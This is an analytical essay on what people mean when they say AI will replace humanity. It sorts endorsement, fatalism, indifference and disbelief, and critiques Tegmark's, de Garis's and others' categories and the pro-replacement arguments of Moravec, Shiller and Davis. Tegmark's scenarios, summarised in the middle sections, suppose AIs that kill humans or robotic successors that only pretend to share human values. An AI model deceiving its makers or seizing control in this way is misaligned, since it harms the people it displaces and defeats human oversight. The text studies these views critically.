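# Endorsement, Fatalism and Indifference in Statements about AI Replacing Humans

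## What are the three stances, and what kind of replacement do they concern?

The sentence "AI will replace us" can express a wish, a resigned forecast, unconcern or a warning. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) and people who want to halt it have both said something close to it, and readers often assume that anyone who says it would be content to see humanity go. The four views have different implications for safety work, which means efforts to prevent replacement or improve its outcome through research, regulation or slower development.

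All four uses occur in practice. In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised a symposium in New York on the "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Afterwards, a researcher from a large AI company told her of the prospect that no humans would survive, "I'm okay with it." *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes another AI company employee, who was resigned to humanity's permanent disempowerment under a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. He said, "It's not my preferred outcome," but thought that nobody could stop it any longer. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and warned of nonhuman minds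 that might "replace us".

Journalists also confuse these stances. In 2025 David A. Price wrote an essay for the *Wall Street Journal* about technologists whom he called "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline of Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* describes them as unconcerned if AI defeats humanity. The headline of Landymore's summary of the same essay, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, attributes hope to them instead, although the article's opening describes some of these people only as "pretty okay" with the prospect.

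Part of the trouble is that speakers usually say what they expect but often leave listeners to guess what they want. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks and effects. They extracted 1,943 conclusions from 493 episodes and sorted the premises behind each one by type. Speakers stated 95.1% of their forecasts outright but left 42.5% of their value judgements unspoken. The second figure is an estimate because the models inferred the unspoken premises, though two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked.

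The same study shows that we can infer little about a speaker's stance from the forecast. Four speakers on its optimistic side argued that biological humans are fragile while machines can hibernate and repair themselves, so machines can carry life and a human legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans die. Two speakers on the pessimistic side started from the same premises and concluded that biological intelligence is a brief phase and that the future belongs to AI.

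### Ranking, influence and weight

Replacement means AI taking humanity's place, whether through human extinction, loss of human control or humans turning into something else. To assign a stance, a reader needs to know how the speaker ranks a future with replacement against one in which humans continue, how much the speaker thinks anyone can influence which future happens, and how much the speaker cares about the question compared with other concerns.

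| Position | What the speaker holds | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | A future in which AI replaces humans ranks at least as high as one in which humans continue, and the speaker favours it | Whether anyone can change the outcome |
| Conditional endorsement | The same, but only if the successor has stated qualities, such as consciousness or moral worth | Whether real AI systems will have those qualities |
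| Fatalism | Replacement will come whatever anyone does | Whether it is good; the speaker may regret it or not |
| Indifference | Neither future is preferable, or the matter carries no weight | Whether replacement is likely, and whether anyone can change it |
| Disbelief | Replacement is impossible or remote, so there is nothing to worry about | How the speaker would rank the futures if replacement were near |

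A speaker who ranks the two futures equally and leaves it there is indifferent. If the speaker still favours replacement, by arguing for it, working towards it or urging others to accept it, the stance is endorsement.

The influence that a speaker believes people have over replacement is *p* − *q*, where *p* is the chance of replacement if nobody tries to prevent it and *q* is the chance if people try as hard as they can. A fatalist puts both chances near 1 and a person in disbelief puts both near 0, so the difference is near 0 in either case. Both would say that prevention isn't worth the effort, the fatalist because it would almost certainly fail and the person in disbelief because it is almost certainly unnecessary. This calculation covers only prevention, so a fatalist may still think that effort can make the outcome better.

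The word "anyone" in the definition of fatalism also excludes people who doubt only their own power to stop. *Being Against Handoverism*, a 2026 newsletter essay, relays Teslo's account of helplessness among people who create AI. She said that some of them want an external force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop on their own. A developer who thinks a government could halt the work is not a fatalist, even if they sound pessimistic.

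Weight needs its own variable because a preference can be too weak to affect what a person does. Someone may mildly prefer that humans continue but never let that affect their vote, career or arguments. Under the definitions above, that person is indifferent, even though they rank one outcome above the other.

Disbelief produces the same calm for a different reason. Koçak and colleagues compare two computer scientists, Yann LeCun, who holds that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable through gradual development, and Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. In their analysis, both men consider human extinction unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will become capable and whether society could recover from a failure. LeCun's lack of alarm therefore depends on a forecast, and evidence against that forecast should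 alarm him, though it would not affect an indifferent person.

Since these variables are separate, one speaker can hold more than one stance. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (a method that trains AI systems through reward), is both a fatalist and an endorser. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him to explain his view of AI succession, Sutton said that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. He reasoned that no authority gives humanity a unified point of view, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and go past the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. These reasons don't imply that succession is good, and Sutton added that it could turn out badly. He encouraged people to think positively about succession and be proud of it only after Patel asked for more,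 and he gave new reasons for doing so, including that understanding intelligence is a great success for science. He also said that people should try to make the future good, so he is a fatalist about whether succession happens but thinks people may have some influence over how it turns out.

Shorter quotations lose this structure. According to *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Sutton said in 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". "Could" is weaker than "inevitable", and someone might advise against resistance because they think it is wrong or because they think it is futile. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why such ideas spread, likewise lists stories of inevitability separately from arguments that AI deserves to inherit the world. It claims that people combine the two because doing so eases their discomfort about building something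 they know is dangerous. The essay offers no measurements to support this psychological conjecture, but the distinction between the two ideas is sound without it.

### Extinction, loss of control and transformation

A ranking also depends on what kind of replacement the speaker has in mind. Teslo's AI company employee did not want humanity to lose control of its future, yet he called that outcome much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. His view can't be understood if both outcomes are treated as the same kind of replacement.

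Some taxonomies group human extinction with permanent disempowerment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion by what people predict, and its "extinction doctrine" covers both outcomes. This makes sense for a classification of dangers, since both follow from losing control of a superintelligence. Its "replacement doctrine" is the forecast that AI will take over some or most of the tasks that people now do, without ending human civilisation. Someone who says "AI will replace us" in that sense is talking about work, and is close to disbelieving that AI will take humanity's place in the world.

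Extinction, in which no humans remain, is the simplest kind of replacement to define. Loss of control in which humans survive is much harder to define. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control comes in degrees, and anyone making a claim about it has to specify who holds it and at what level. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts the systems they rely on. The paper also draws on Bales (2024), which distinguishes domination, where AI systems exercise power over humans, from incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to obtain desirable things, and disenfranchisement, where they play the key role in determining humanity's future. A comfortable population could be disenfranchised without noticing any domination.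 Handover, in which humans survive but give AI systems authority over the direction of society, is the voluntary form of losing control. It is still disputed, and *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports a clash over it among AI executives.

Transformation means that humans become something else by enhancing their bodies and brains, merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. At the New York symposium, Samuel met transhumanists, who hoped to keep some version of humanity going on different hardware, and posthumanists, who wanted descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. The kinds of replacement can also occur together. One biologist there looked forward to a merger of humans with AI and expected only a select group to make it through, so he foresaw transformation for a few and, apparently, an end for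 everyone else.

When a speaker does not say what kind of replacement they mean, readers supply one. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) describes how readers interpreted an open letter from Scott Alexander, an influential blogger, to the psychologist Steven Pinker. Alexander contrasted a future in which scientists get the time to make superintelligence safe with one in which a permanent ban leaves humanity in "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Many readers took him to prefer human disempowerment under a benevolent AI, while Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, took him to want humans transformed into digital beings, though the quoted passage specifies neither.

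### What "successionism" covers

Endorsement of replacement is usually called successionism, the view that AI should succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Samuel defines AI successionists as people who think that AI is humanity's "rightful heir" and the next step in cosmic evolution. They argue that because AIs could become our moral superiors, it is wrong to hold them down or even to align them with human values, and people should hand over control of the world to them, even if humans go extinct. The physicist Max Tegmark's older label "digital utopian", for people who see digital life as the natural and desirable next step in evolution, partly overlaps with successionism.

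In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that the term "successionism" covers only displacement, in which people build separate, autonomous AIs that push humanity aside. It leaves out people who want posthumans to take over but want to become those posthumans themselves. Many of them reject successionism, Torres points out, because it would exclude them. A reader who looks only for successionists will therefore overlook anyone who favours replacement by transformation. This part of the objection holds whatever one thinks of Torres's politics, and Samuel's reporting supports it, since not everyone she met accepted the label.

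Torres makes the wider and contested claim that the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley is closely tied to a wish to see our biological species superseded. Torres calls this worldview TESCREAL, after the initials of seven movements from transhumanism to longtermism. Torres says that Sam Altman of OpenAI "doesn't appear to be an AI successionist", and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Torres links such people to a desire for extinction by predicting that posthumans would find ordinary humans useless and in the way, so whoever wants posthumans will get extinction as well. Torres accepts that a person can in theory want posthumans without extinction, and calls this the "coexistence view", but thinks it wholly implausible. That may be right, but a person who wrongly expects coexistence is mistaken about consequences and does not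 necessarily want humans gone.

Other observers describe the mood differently. Teslo found that successionism did not seem common in San Francisco and that most people there wanted humanity to survive. Samuel says the view is not fringe and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. Neither measured how common the view is. Teslo had lived in the city for three weeks, and Samuel was at an event whose guests Faggella had invited. Amodei called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduced in November 2026. He was rejecting one kind of replacement, loss of control, but did not address transformation, the kind Torres has in mind when writing about him.

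### Four questions for any statement

A reader can put the same questions to any remark about replacement:

1. Which replacement does the speaker mean?
2. Does the speaker say that it is good?
3. Does the speaker say that anyone can change it?
4. What would the speaker give up to change it?

A speaker who says only "AI will replace us" has answered none of these questions, so the statement doesn't establish a stance until they say more. Sometimes a single phrase gives two answers. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, defines handoverism as the idea that humanity "will, or should" hand control of its future to AI. "Will" at least partly answers the question about change, and "should" answers the one about value. Someone called a handoverist may hold only one of these views.

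Teslo's AI company employee answers more of these questions than most people do. He means loss of control with humans surviving, which he ranks below continued human control and above extinction, and he believes that nobody can now prevent it. He is a fatalist who regrets the outcome he expects, but we don't know what he would give up to avoid it. He still works at the company, but a fatalist's inaction is weak evidence that he is indifferent. If superintelligence will come anyway, as he believes, he would lose his job by resigning and save nobody. The last question therefore has to be hypothetical for a fatalist. If a treaty could stop superintelligence, but he had to give up his salary and the medical advances he hopes for, would he want his government to sign it?

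## What do Tegmark's categories capture, and what do they miss?

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) sorts opinions about superhuman AI by when, if ever, people expect it to arrive and whether they think it will be good for humanity. His threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. He names three schools of thought, each of which includes world-leading experts, and adds a fourth group in a figure caption.

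- Digital utopians think that AGI will come, most of them within twenty to a hundred years, and that it is virtually certain to be good.
- Techno-sceptics think that superhuman AGI is too hard to build for hundreds of years, so worrying about it now is silly.
- The beneficial-AI movement thinks that concern is justified and useful, because safety research and discussion now raise the chance of a good outcome.
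- Luddites are convinced that the outcome will be bad, and they oppose AI.

The scheme is good at separating utopians from sceptics, who both think that people shouldn't worry but, Tegmark observes, agree on little else. Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said he was 100% sure that human-level AGI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime, and when Tegmark asked whether he meant 99%, he refused to lower the figure. Both remarks express disbelief. Tegmark warns that someone who knows only Ng's line about Mars may think Ng doesn't care about AI safety. Ng does care, but he expects advanced AI to arrive later and so gives priority to nearer problems. Tegmark distinguishes disbelief from indifference when he writes about Ng, but neither of his two questions would reveal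 the difference.

Another drawback of sorting people by date is that the labels go out of date. The median AI researcher polled by the organisers of a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico expected human-level AGI by 2055. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, a later statement from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, reports that leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years. Someone who expected AGI in forty years held the typical view in Puerto Rico but would look like a sceptic beside those experts.

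### The digital-utopian definition

In the main text of his first chapter, Tegmark defines digital utopianism as the position that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in the evolution of the cosmos, and that the outcome is "almost certain to be good" if people let digital minds be free and don't try to stop or enslave them. The definition combines a claim about nature, a preference, some advice and a forecast, and a person can accept any one of these and reject the rest.

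Calling someone a digital utopian doesn't establish that they are a fatalist. Describing digital life as "natural" suggests that it is inevitable but doesn't imply it, since people can stop natural processes, as doctors did with smallpox. The advice in the second clause doesn't show that someone is a fatalist either, because non-fatalists can also advise against resistance. Larry Page, the Google co-founder who is Tegmark's leading example, worried that fear of AI would delay the digital utopia, which implies that people can affect at least its timing.

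"Desirable" expresses endorsement of digital life, which need not mean the end of humans. A digital utopian could hope for both to live side by side. Leaving digital minds free does mean giving up lasting control over them, and if they were far more capable than people, humans would probably lose control of society too. Humans could lose control without going extinct, however, and Tegmark's own examples of digital utopians foresee different kinds of replacement. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that humans would "silently fade away" like aged parents. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who according to Tegmark continued Moravec's tradition, expects people to be transformed by merging with their machines.

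It also matters for whom the outcome is desirable. In the figure caption, Tegmark asks whether AGI will be good for humanity, while his longer definition concerns the evolution of the cosmos. Anyone who thinks human extinction would be bad for humans but good for the universe would answer no to the caption's question and yes to one about the cosmos. Later in the book, Tegmark describes such people, who are so angry about how humans treat one another and other living things that they hope a more deserving form of life will replace us. They endorse replacement, but their answer to the caption's question would put them on the pessimistic side of the figure with the Luddites.

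Tegmark's definition of a digital utopian ends with the claim that the outcome is "almost certain to be good", which removes the reason for worry. This claim is a forecast, so evidence can weaken it without changing someone's preference for replacement. Tegmark lists Richard Sutton as a digital utopian because Sutton passionately defended the position in Puerto Rico. Sutton later admitted to Patel that succession could turn out badly, which conflicts with the forecast, but he still endorses replacement.

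### What the two questions leave out

Tegmark thinks people can influence the outcome. In an interview for Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, he said he expected a great outcome if people did the right things, such as funding safety research, negotiating a treaty to limit lethal autonomous weapons and sharing the wealth that automation creates. He contrasted this with optimism that the sun will rise "regardless of what we do". The same belief in human influence is part of his definition of the beneficial-AI movement. But neither of his two questions is about influence, so people who give the same answers may still disagree about whether effort matters.

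Suppose two researchers expect AGI in the same year and each gives it a 60% chance of turning out well. The first thinks the chance is 60% whatever anyone does. The second thinks it is 30% without serious safety work and 90% with it, and that the work is as likely as not to happen, so her overall estimate is also 60% (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 90%). They would occupy the same point in Tegmark's figure, even though only the second thinks safety work would improve the chance of a good outcome.

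The scheme is least helpful for classifying a regretful fatalist, such as Teslo's AI company employee. Unlike a techno-sceptic, he expects AI to replace humans, and he regrets it too much to be a digital utopian. He could agree with members of the beneficial-AI movement that concern is justified, but not that it is useful. He shares the Luddites' gloom, but they oppose AI and he works for a company that builds it.

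"Luddite" is also a poor label because, as Tegmark notes, people usually use it as an insult for a technophobe who resists progress and inevitable change. Accepting the label therefore means accepting that resistance is futile. In 2017, Tegmark himself had little hope of stopping technology. He argued in the book that only a global totalitarian state could enforce a broad ban on a transformative technology, because any group that defected would gain enough wealth and power to take over. He told Vice that halting technology altogether was unrealistic and a "suicide recipe", since an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually wipe out a humanity that had stopped improving its tools.

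The Future of Life Institute later published a call to prohibit superintelligence but continue developing controllable AI tools for health, energy and education. Its supporters fear superintelligence as much as a Luddite does, but they want other kinds of AI and believe a prohibition could work. Tegmark's 2017 definition of a Luddite describes them badly because it does not distinguish opposition to superintelligence from opposition to all AI.

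The two questions also don't measure how much a person cares about the outcome. Someone near the middle of the scale from bad to good might expect mixed results, be unsure what to expect, or not care, and only the last of these is indifference. Tegmark argues that a modest investment in safety research makes sense if the risk is merely non-negligible, just as home insurance makes sense when there is a small chance of fire. This argument doesn't work for indifferent people, who don't care about the outcome, or for fatalists, who don't think research can change it.

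### Conquerors and descendants

Later in the book, Tegmark describes possible futures and asks readers how they would feel about them, which comes closer to establishing a preference than the categories in his first chapter do. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve of these futures, several of which involve a loss of human control without extinction. Under a "benevolent dictator", an AI openly runs society and most people approve. A "protector god" lets people feel that they control their own destiny and hides so well that many doubt it exists. A "zookeeper" keeps some humans, who lament their fate. A speaker who accepts loss of control could mean any of these three futures, but would probably not accept all of them.

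In two of the scenarios, AI replaces humans through extinction. In "conquerors", one or more AIs kill everyone, perhaps because they see humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. Tegmark compares humanity to elephants 100,000 years ago, which could not have guessed that humans would one day kill them to carve their tusks, or how humans would do it. He also argues that defeating humans would not prove the AIs morally better. Their civilisation might have goals that we would respect, or it might resemble the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that turns everything it can reach into paper clips.

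A story that Tegmark adapts from Moravec makes it harder to take comfort in a successor's achievements. Humans receive a computer program by radio from another civilisation and run it. The program is an AI that improves itself, takes over the solar system and covers the planets with factories. The last people die believing that it must be doing something magnificent, but it only builds enormous antennas and rebroadcasts the message that the humans received, like a computer virus on a cosmic scale. These people could see how powerful the successor was, but they couldn't tell from its power whether what it was doing had any value.

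In "descendants", the AIs give humanity a graceful exit. Every person receives a robotic child who learns from them, adopts their values and makes them proud. A worldwide one-child policy gradually reduces the human population to zero, although falling birth rates might do the same without a policy. The last generation of humans feels it is the most fortunate in history.

Tegmark then argues that the two scenarios are remarkably similar over the billions of years that follow. They differ in how the AIs treat the last humans, how happy those humans are and what they believe will happen after they die. The robotic children might only be pretending to share their parents' values and might start making paper clips once the parents were gone. Tegmark compares any guarantee about their behaviour to a will that nobody is left to enforce.

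The labels "conquerors" and "descendants" each combine how humanity ends with how worthwhile its successor is, but conquerors could build a civilisation worth having, and descendants could lack the qualities they seemed to have. So when someone says they would welcome AI descendants, we can't tell whether they care about the gentle ending or the successor's qualities. It would help to ask whether they would accept a violent takeover by an admirable successor, and whether they would accept a painless one by a worthless successor. Someone who would accept only the painless takeover cares most about how the last humans fare, while someone who would accept only the violent one cares most about the successor's qualities and is a conditional endorser in the sense used here.

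### The reader survey

The Future of Life Institute also asked the public to choose among these futures. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) gives running results from the first 14,866 people to answer a questionnaire that accompanied the book. Respondents first answered questions on the same subjects as the figure, how soon AI will outperform humans at all intellectual tasks and whether to welcome or fear it. They then said whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, and whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious. They also said what a future civilisation should strive for and whether life should spread into the cosmos. Finally, they chose the scenario they preferred from the twelve.

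The respondents were people who came across the invitation, which also promoted the book, and chose to take part, so we can't infer from the results what the public or AI researchers as a whole want. Even a random sample would have left some of the stances unclear. A favourite scenario is only a first choice, and two people who both prefer an egalitarian utopia without superintelligence may disagree completely about the descendants scenario. The question about control is more useful because it assumes that superintelligence arrives, so even a person who thinks it never will can say who should be in charge.

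None of the questions concerned whether anyone can change the outcome. Tegmark introduced the section on preferences by urging readers not to ask what will happen as if the future were predetermined. That is sensible advice for people who can influence events, but it assumes that the future is open to change, which a fatalist disputes. A fatalist who honestly said which outcome they wanted would look the same as someone who hoped to bring that outcome about.

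The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a national survey of 2,000 American adults, whose participation did not depend on interest in one book. Three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development, and a majority did not support developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. People who ask for regulation presumably think it can achieve something, so these answers are some evidence against widespread fatalism. They don't show how respondents would rank a safe AI successor against a future that humans continue to run.

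### Sorting by preference and by forecast

In his 2005 book *The Artilect War*, AI researcher Hugo de Garis grouped people mainly by what they want. Cosmists want to build "artilects", his word for artificial intellects vastly superior to human ones, and accept the risk that these might exterminate humanity. Terrans oppose building them because of that risk. Cyborgists want to become artilects by adding machine components to their brains. De Garis expected the disagreement between Cosmists and Terrans to end in a war that would kill billions.

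De Garis's scheme makes some distinctions that Tegmark's leaves out. A Cosmist can favour building artilects while fearing the result, whereas a digital utopian, by definition, is almost certain that the result will be good. The separate category for Cyborgists also distinguishes transforming humans from creating independent machines. But de Garis's categories barely distinguish people by whether they expect to get what they want. Teslo's employee would probably be a Terran, since he would rather humans stayed in control, and so would a campaigner trying to ban superintelligence. They want much the same thing, but only the campaigner thinks he can get it. Indifferent people also fit none of de Garis's three groups.

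Amadori and colleagues sort experts by forecast instead. Besides the extinction and replacement doctrines, they describe a dominance doctrine, which holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Adherents of the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree on how fast AI will advance and how capable it will become, but they disagree about whether the builders can keep control of a superintelligence. Sorting by forecast is useful for planning national security, but experts who share a forecast may want opposite things. Someone who looks forward to human extinction and someone trying to prevent it both belong to the extinction doctrine if they think extinction is likely.

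The name "replacement doctrine" is confusing because the doctrine is about replacing human tasks rather than humans themselves. Some of its adherents expect only partial automation. Others expect machines to do nearly all economically valuable work, but even they think people will still take part in the economy as owners of capital and as consumers. Amadori and colleagues also use "replace" to explain the extinction doctrine. In one route to extinction, AI systems replace humans in economic, political and social functions until people have ceded control. So a person who says "AI will replace us at work" may think the process will stop there, or may be describing an early stage of losing control. To find out which, we have to ask whether they expect people to keep political control once machines do the work.

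In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen instead groups people by shared beliefs, friendships, events and funding, and warns that a person's group isn't enough to establish exactly what they believe. Beliefs also change. Around 1998, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky declared that the "Interim Meaning of Life" was to reach the singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, as fast as possible. He now wants AI development to stop. Any label for him, or any stance inferred from his writing, therefore needs a date.

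For each label, the table shows how its holders rank the futures, how much influence they think people have and how important they consider the matter. "Open" means we can't tell from the label alone.

| Label | Ranking | Influence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital utopian | Favours digital life; open on whether humans should continue | Open | Open |
| Techno-sceptic | Open | Nothing to prevent for centuries | Open; disbelief explains the calm |
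| Beneficial-AI movement | Wants a good outcome; open on whether that could include replacement | Safety work improves the odds | Enough to act |
| Luddite | Expects AI to be bad for humanity | Open | Enough to oppose AI |
| Cosmist | Favours artilects despite the risk of extinction | Open | Enough to fight a war, in de Garis's forecast |
| Terran | Puts human survival first | Open | Enough to fight a war, in de Garis's forecast |
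| Cyborgist | Favours transformation | Open | Open |
| Dominance doctrine | Open | The builders can keep control of AI | Open |
| Extinction doctrine | Open | Open; loss of control is likely on the present course | Open |
| Replacement doctrine | Open; concerns tasks | Open | Open |

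## What do people who endorse replacement approve of?

Two people who both look forward to AI successors may want quite different things. One may hope that humans will gradually stop having children, while the other only wants AI to make the decisions that governments make now. They may also disagree about how good the successor has to be. Endorsement comes in grades, depending on how far a speaker goes from judging a future to asking people to bring it about:

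- Comparing: the speaker estimates how much a future run by AI would be worth but doesn't favour it. This falls short of endorsement.
- Welcoming: the speaker presents replacement as good news and encourages others to see it that way, as Richard Sutton does.
- Recommending: the speaker thinks people should bring replacement about once a suitable successor is possible.
- Aiming: the speaker thinks AI developers should already be working towards a successor.
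- Approving unconditionally: the speaker is happy for AI to take over, whatever it turns out to want.

Most people who endorse replacement attach conditions, which is possible at every grade except the last. In San Francisco, Teslo overheard people who could accept the end of humanity as long as whatever came next was better. Writers who have argued for replacement at length disagree about what "better" means and whether anyone has to check that the replacement meets that standard.

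### Moravec's offspring

Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) presents intelligent machines as humanity's children. According to Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, the forecast behind the book was that machines would be our intellectual equals by 2040. Moravec reached it by plotting the growth of computing power and estimating the power of the human brain. His line about humans who "silently fade away" like aged parents suggests that humans would gradually retire as machines outgrew them, without being killed.

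Moravec also thought that humans could become machines. A person might copy their mind into software and send it at the speed of light to a mechanical body on another planet. He begins his case for this by complaining that, although our genes usually survive in our children and relatives, "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us." That is a reason to want to become machines but not to welcome independent ones, since a robot that had never been human would not preserve anyone's memories.

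Moravec connects the two possibilities by arguing that any mind that hopes to be immortal must keep adapting from the inside, whether it began as a human or as a machine. After enough adaptation, a copied human might have little in common with the original. He nevertheless says that we face "not oblivion" but a "postbiological" future. Rasmus, who reviewed the book, thought it was about people integrating with their technology, whereas a reader who knows only the line about aged parents would expect people to die out.

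In these passages Moravec welcomes replacement without setting conditions on what the successors should value. He knew that a powerful successor might be pointless, since he wrote the story that Tegmark adapted, in which an alien program fills the solar system with antennas. But the story doesn't show whether Moravec would have wanted humans to resist such a successor.

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, uses the idea of offspring for a more limited purpose, arguing that creating beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could make our own lives more meaningful. One of his reasons concerns what he calls the collective afterlife, the human-like lives that continue after we die. Someone could accept this argument and still want human children to be born, so approving of artificial offspring doesn't by itself mean endorsing replacement.

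### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), a paper in the journal *Bioethics*, argues that humans should engineer their own extinction. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
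2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Resources are finite, and the same land, energy and materials could support more well-being in artificial creatures than in humans.
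5. Humanity could die out gradually and in relative comfort, so the cost to existing people would be low.
6. Therefore, once such creatures are possible, humans should engineer their own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller assumes the first two premises. He defends the third, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, by comparing it with a principle most people already accept, that it is wrong to benefit ourselves when doing so harms future generations far more than it helps us. His example is global warming. A different climate policy would lead different people to meet and have different children, so the people who suffer most from warming would not have existed without the policy that caused it. Few of us think this excuses the polluters. Shiller argues that if we have duties to future people whoever they turn out to be, we should help them as well as avoid harming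 them.

Someone might reply that harming people is worse than failing to help them. Shiller answers that this distinction is hard to apply to the distant future, where each policy brings a different group of people into existence and nobody in particular ends up better or worse off. He adds that most policies with large effects on the future do some harm and some good. If only the harm counted, we could never adopt a policy that was good overall but did serious harm. This last point shows that benefits must count for something, though not that they count as much as harms. But if the benefits were as large as Shiller expects, giving them half the weight wouldn't do much to protect humanity.

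Shiller's case for creating artificial people becomes a case against creating human ones because resources are scarce. With unlimited resources, people could create both. But if an artificial life contained twice the well-being of a human life and used a tenth of the resources, the same resources used for artificial lives would produce twenty times as much well-being. Scarcity doesn't require complete human extinction, however. He accepts that small communities of humans could remain for the sake of diversity, since they would use only a trivial share of the planet's resources.

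He also rules out force and suicide, and he doesn't want to bar anyone from having natural children. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" for us to do as a species, but leaves open whether we have a duty to do it. One method he suggests is making each generation significantly smaller than the last. If each were half the size, a population of eight billion would take about 33 generations to shrink to one person, and nobody would have to die early.

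Shiller gives two reasons for not improving humans instead. It will probably be easier to design good lives from scratch than to repair bodies and minds that evolved under other pressures, and even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. He also argues that if struggle and failure make our lives better, as some say, designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections were good for them, and that humans are very unlikely to have the ideal amount of misery already. Both arguments depend on how well designers could control their creations. If they had only rough control over how an artificial mind turned out, they might reproduce our vices or introduce worse ones.

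Shiller's approval therefore depends on the AI having experiences. An AI without them would have no well-being, so his argument gives us no reason to make way for it, and his concern for future generations is a reason to oppose it. He grants that it is "very reasonable" to doubt whether we could ever know that we had created artificial minds. He also says that readers who find his conclusion absurd can treat the argument as evidence that one of its assumptions is false. He himself thinks we should have the grace to step aside if such creatures become possible.

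### Davis's cosmic purpose

Ginevra Lily Davis thinks humanity may exist to create superintelligence. In Arena's *The Silicon Man*, she develops Elon Musk's comparison of humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer, loads the main software and then has nothing more to do. Davis says things in nature can have a purpose without a designer. A finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts, because the need to crack nuts is why such beaks exist. Computers could never have assembled themselves in an ancient ocean, but carbon-based life could evolve there and eventually build them.

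The comparison with the beak doesn't work. Finches have curved beaks because ancestors with such beaks ate better and left more offspring. Natural selection cannot favour a trait for a future benefit, so it cannot have favoured our ancestors' traits because their descendants would one day build a superintelligence. Superintelligence could be the most important thing humans ever make without being the purpose of human existence.

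Davis thinks people want a purpose that is cosmic in scale, relevant to ordinary lives and good. To show that not every purpose would satisfy them, she borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which people learn that aliens bred them for food. The discovery would explain why humans exist, but few would accept it as the meaning of life. She argues that superintelligence is relevant to ordinary lives because developers train AI on so much human writing that it would carry small traces of nearly everyone who has posted online.

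She approves only if the purpose is good, which means the superintelligence must be worth creating in itself. She calls this the most tenuous part of her case, yet she doesn't ask anyone to check it before going ahead. She thinks there is probably nothing humans can do to ensure that superintelligence goes well for them, and she describes creating it as an act of trust and a bet. She argues that if anything really matters, its value is part of the fabric of the universe, and silicon minds should be able to find it. She adds that we lose nothing when a superintelligence destroys everything we hold dear if nothing matters in the first place.

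Both halves of this argument are doubtful. A mind might recognise what is good without wanting to pursue it. Davis also overlooks the possibility that things matter because creatures care about them. A child's recovery from an illness matters to her parents whether or not goodness exists independently of what anyone cares about, and they would lose something if a machine prevented her recovery.

Davis approves of building superintelligence and accepts that humans will probably lose control and may die out. She imagines aliens arriving in 10,000 years to find AIs but no people, and suggests human life could still have been meaningful. Teslo discusses her essay under the heading "Some want us to die", which overstates Davis's position, since Davis says she doesn't know what will happen and never calls for anyone's death. She would presumably regret a bad successor, but her condition gives her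 little reason to oppose one in advance, because she is willing to build superintelligence without knowing whether it will be good.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella thinks a successor to humanity has to be worthy. In his view, the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a mind so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide where life goes next. In June 2025, a few months before his New York symposium, he held a similar event, which *WIRED* described in an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

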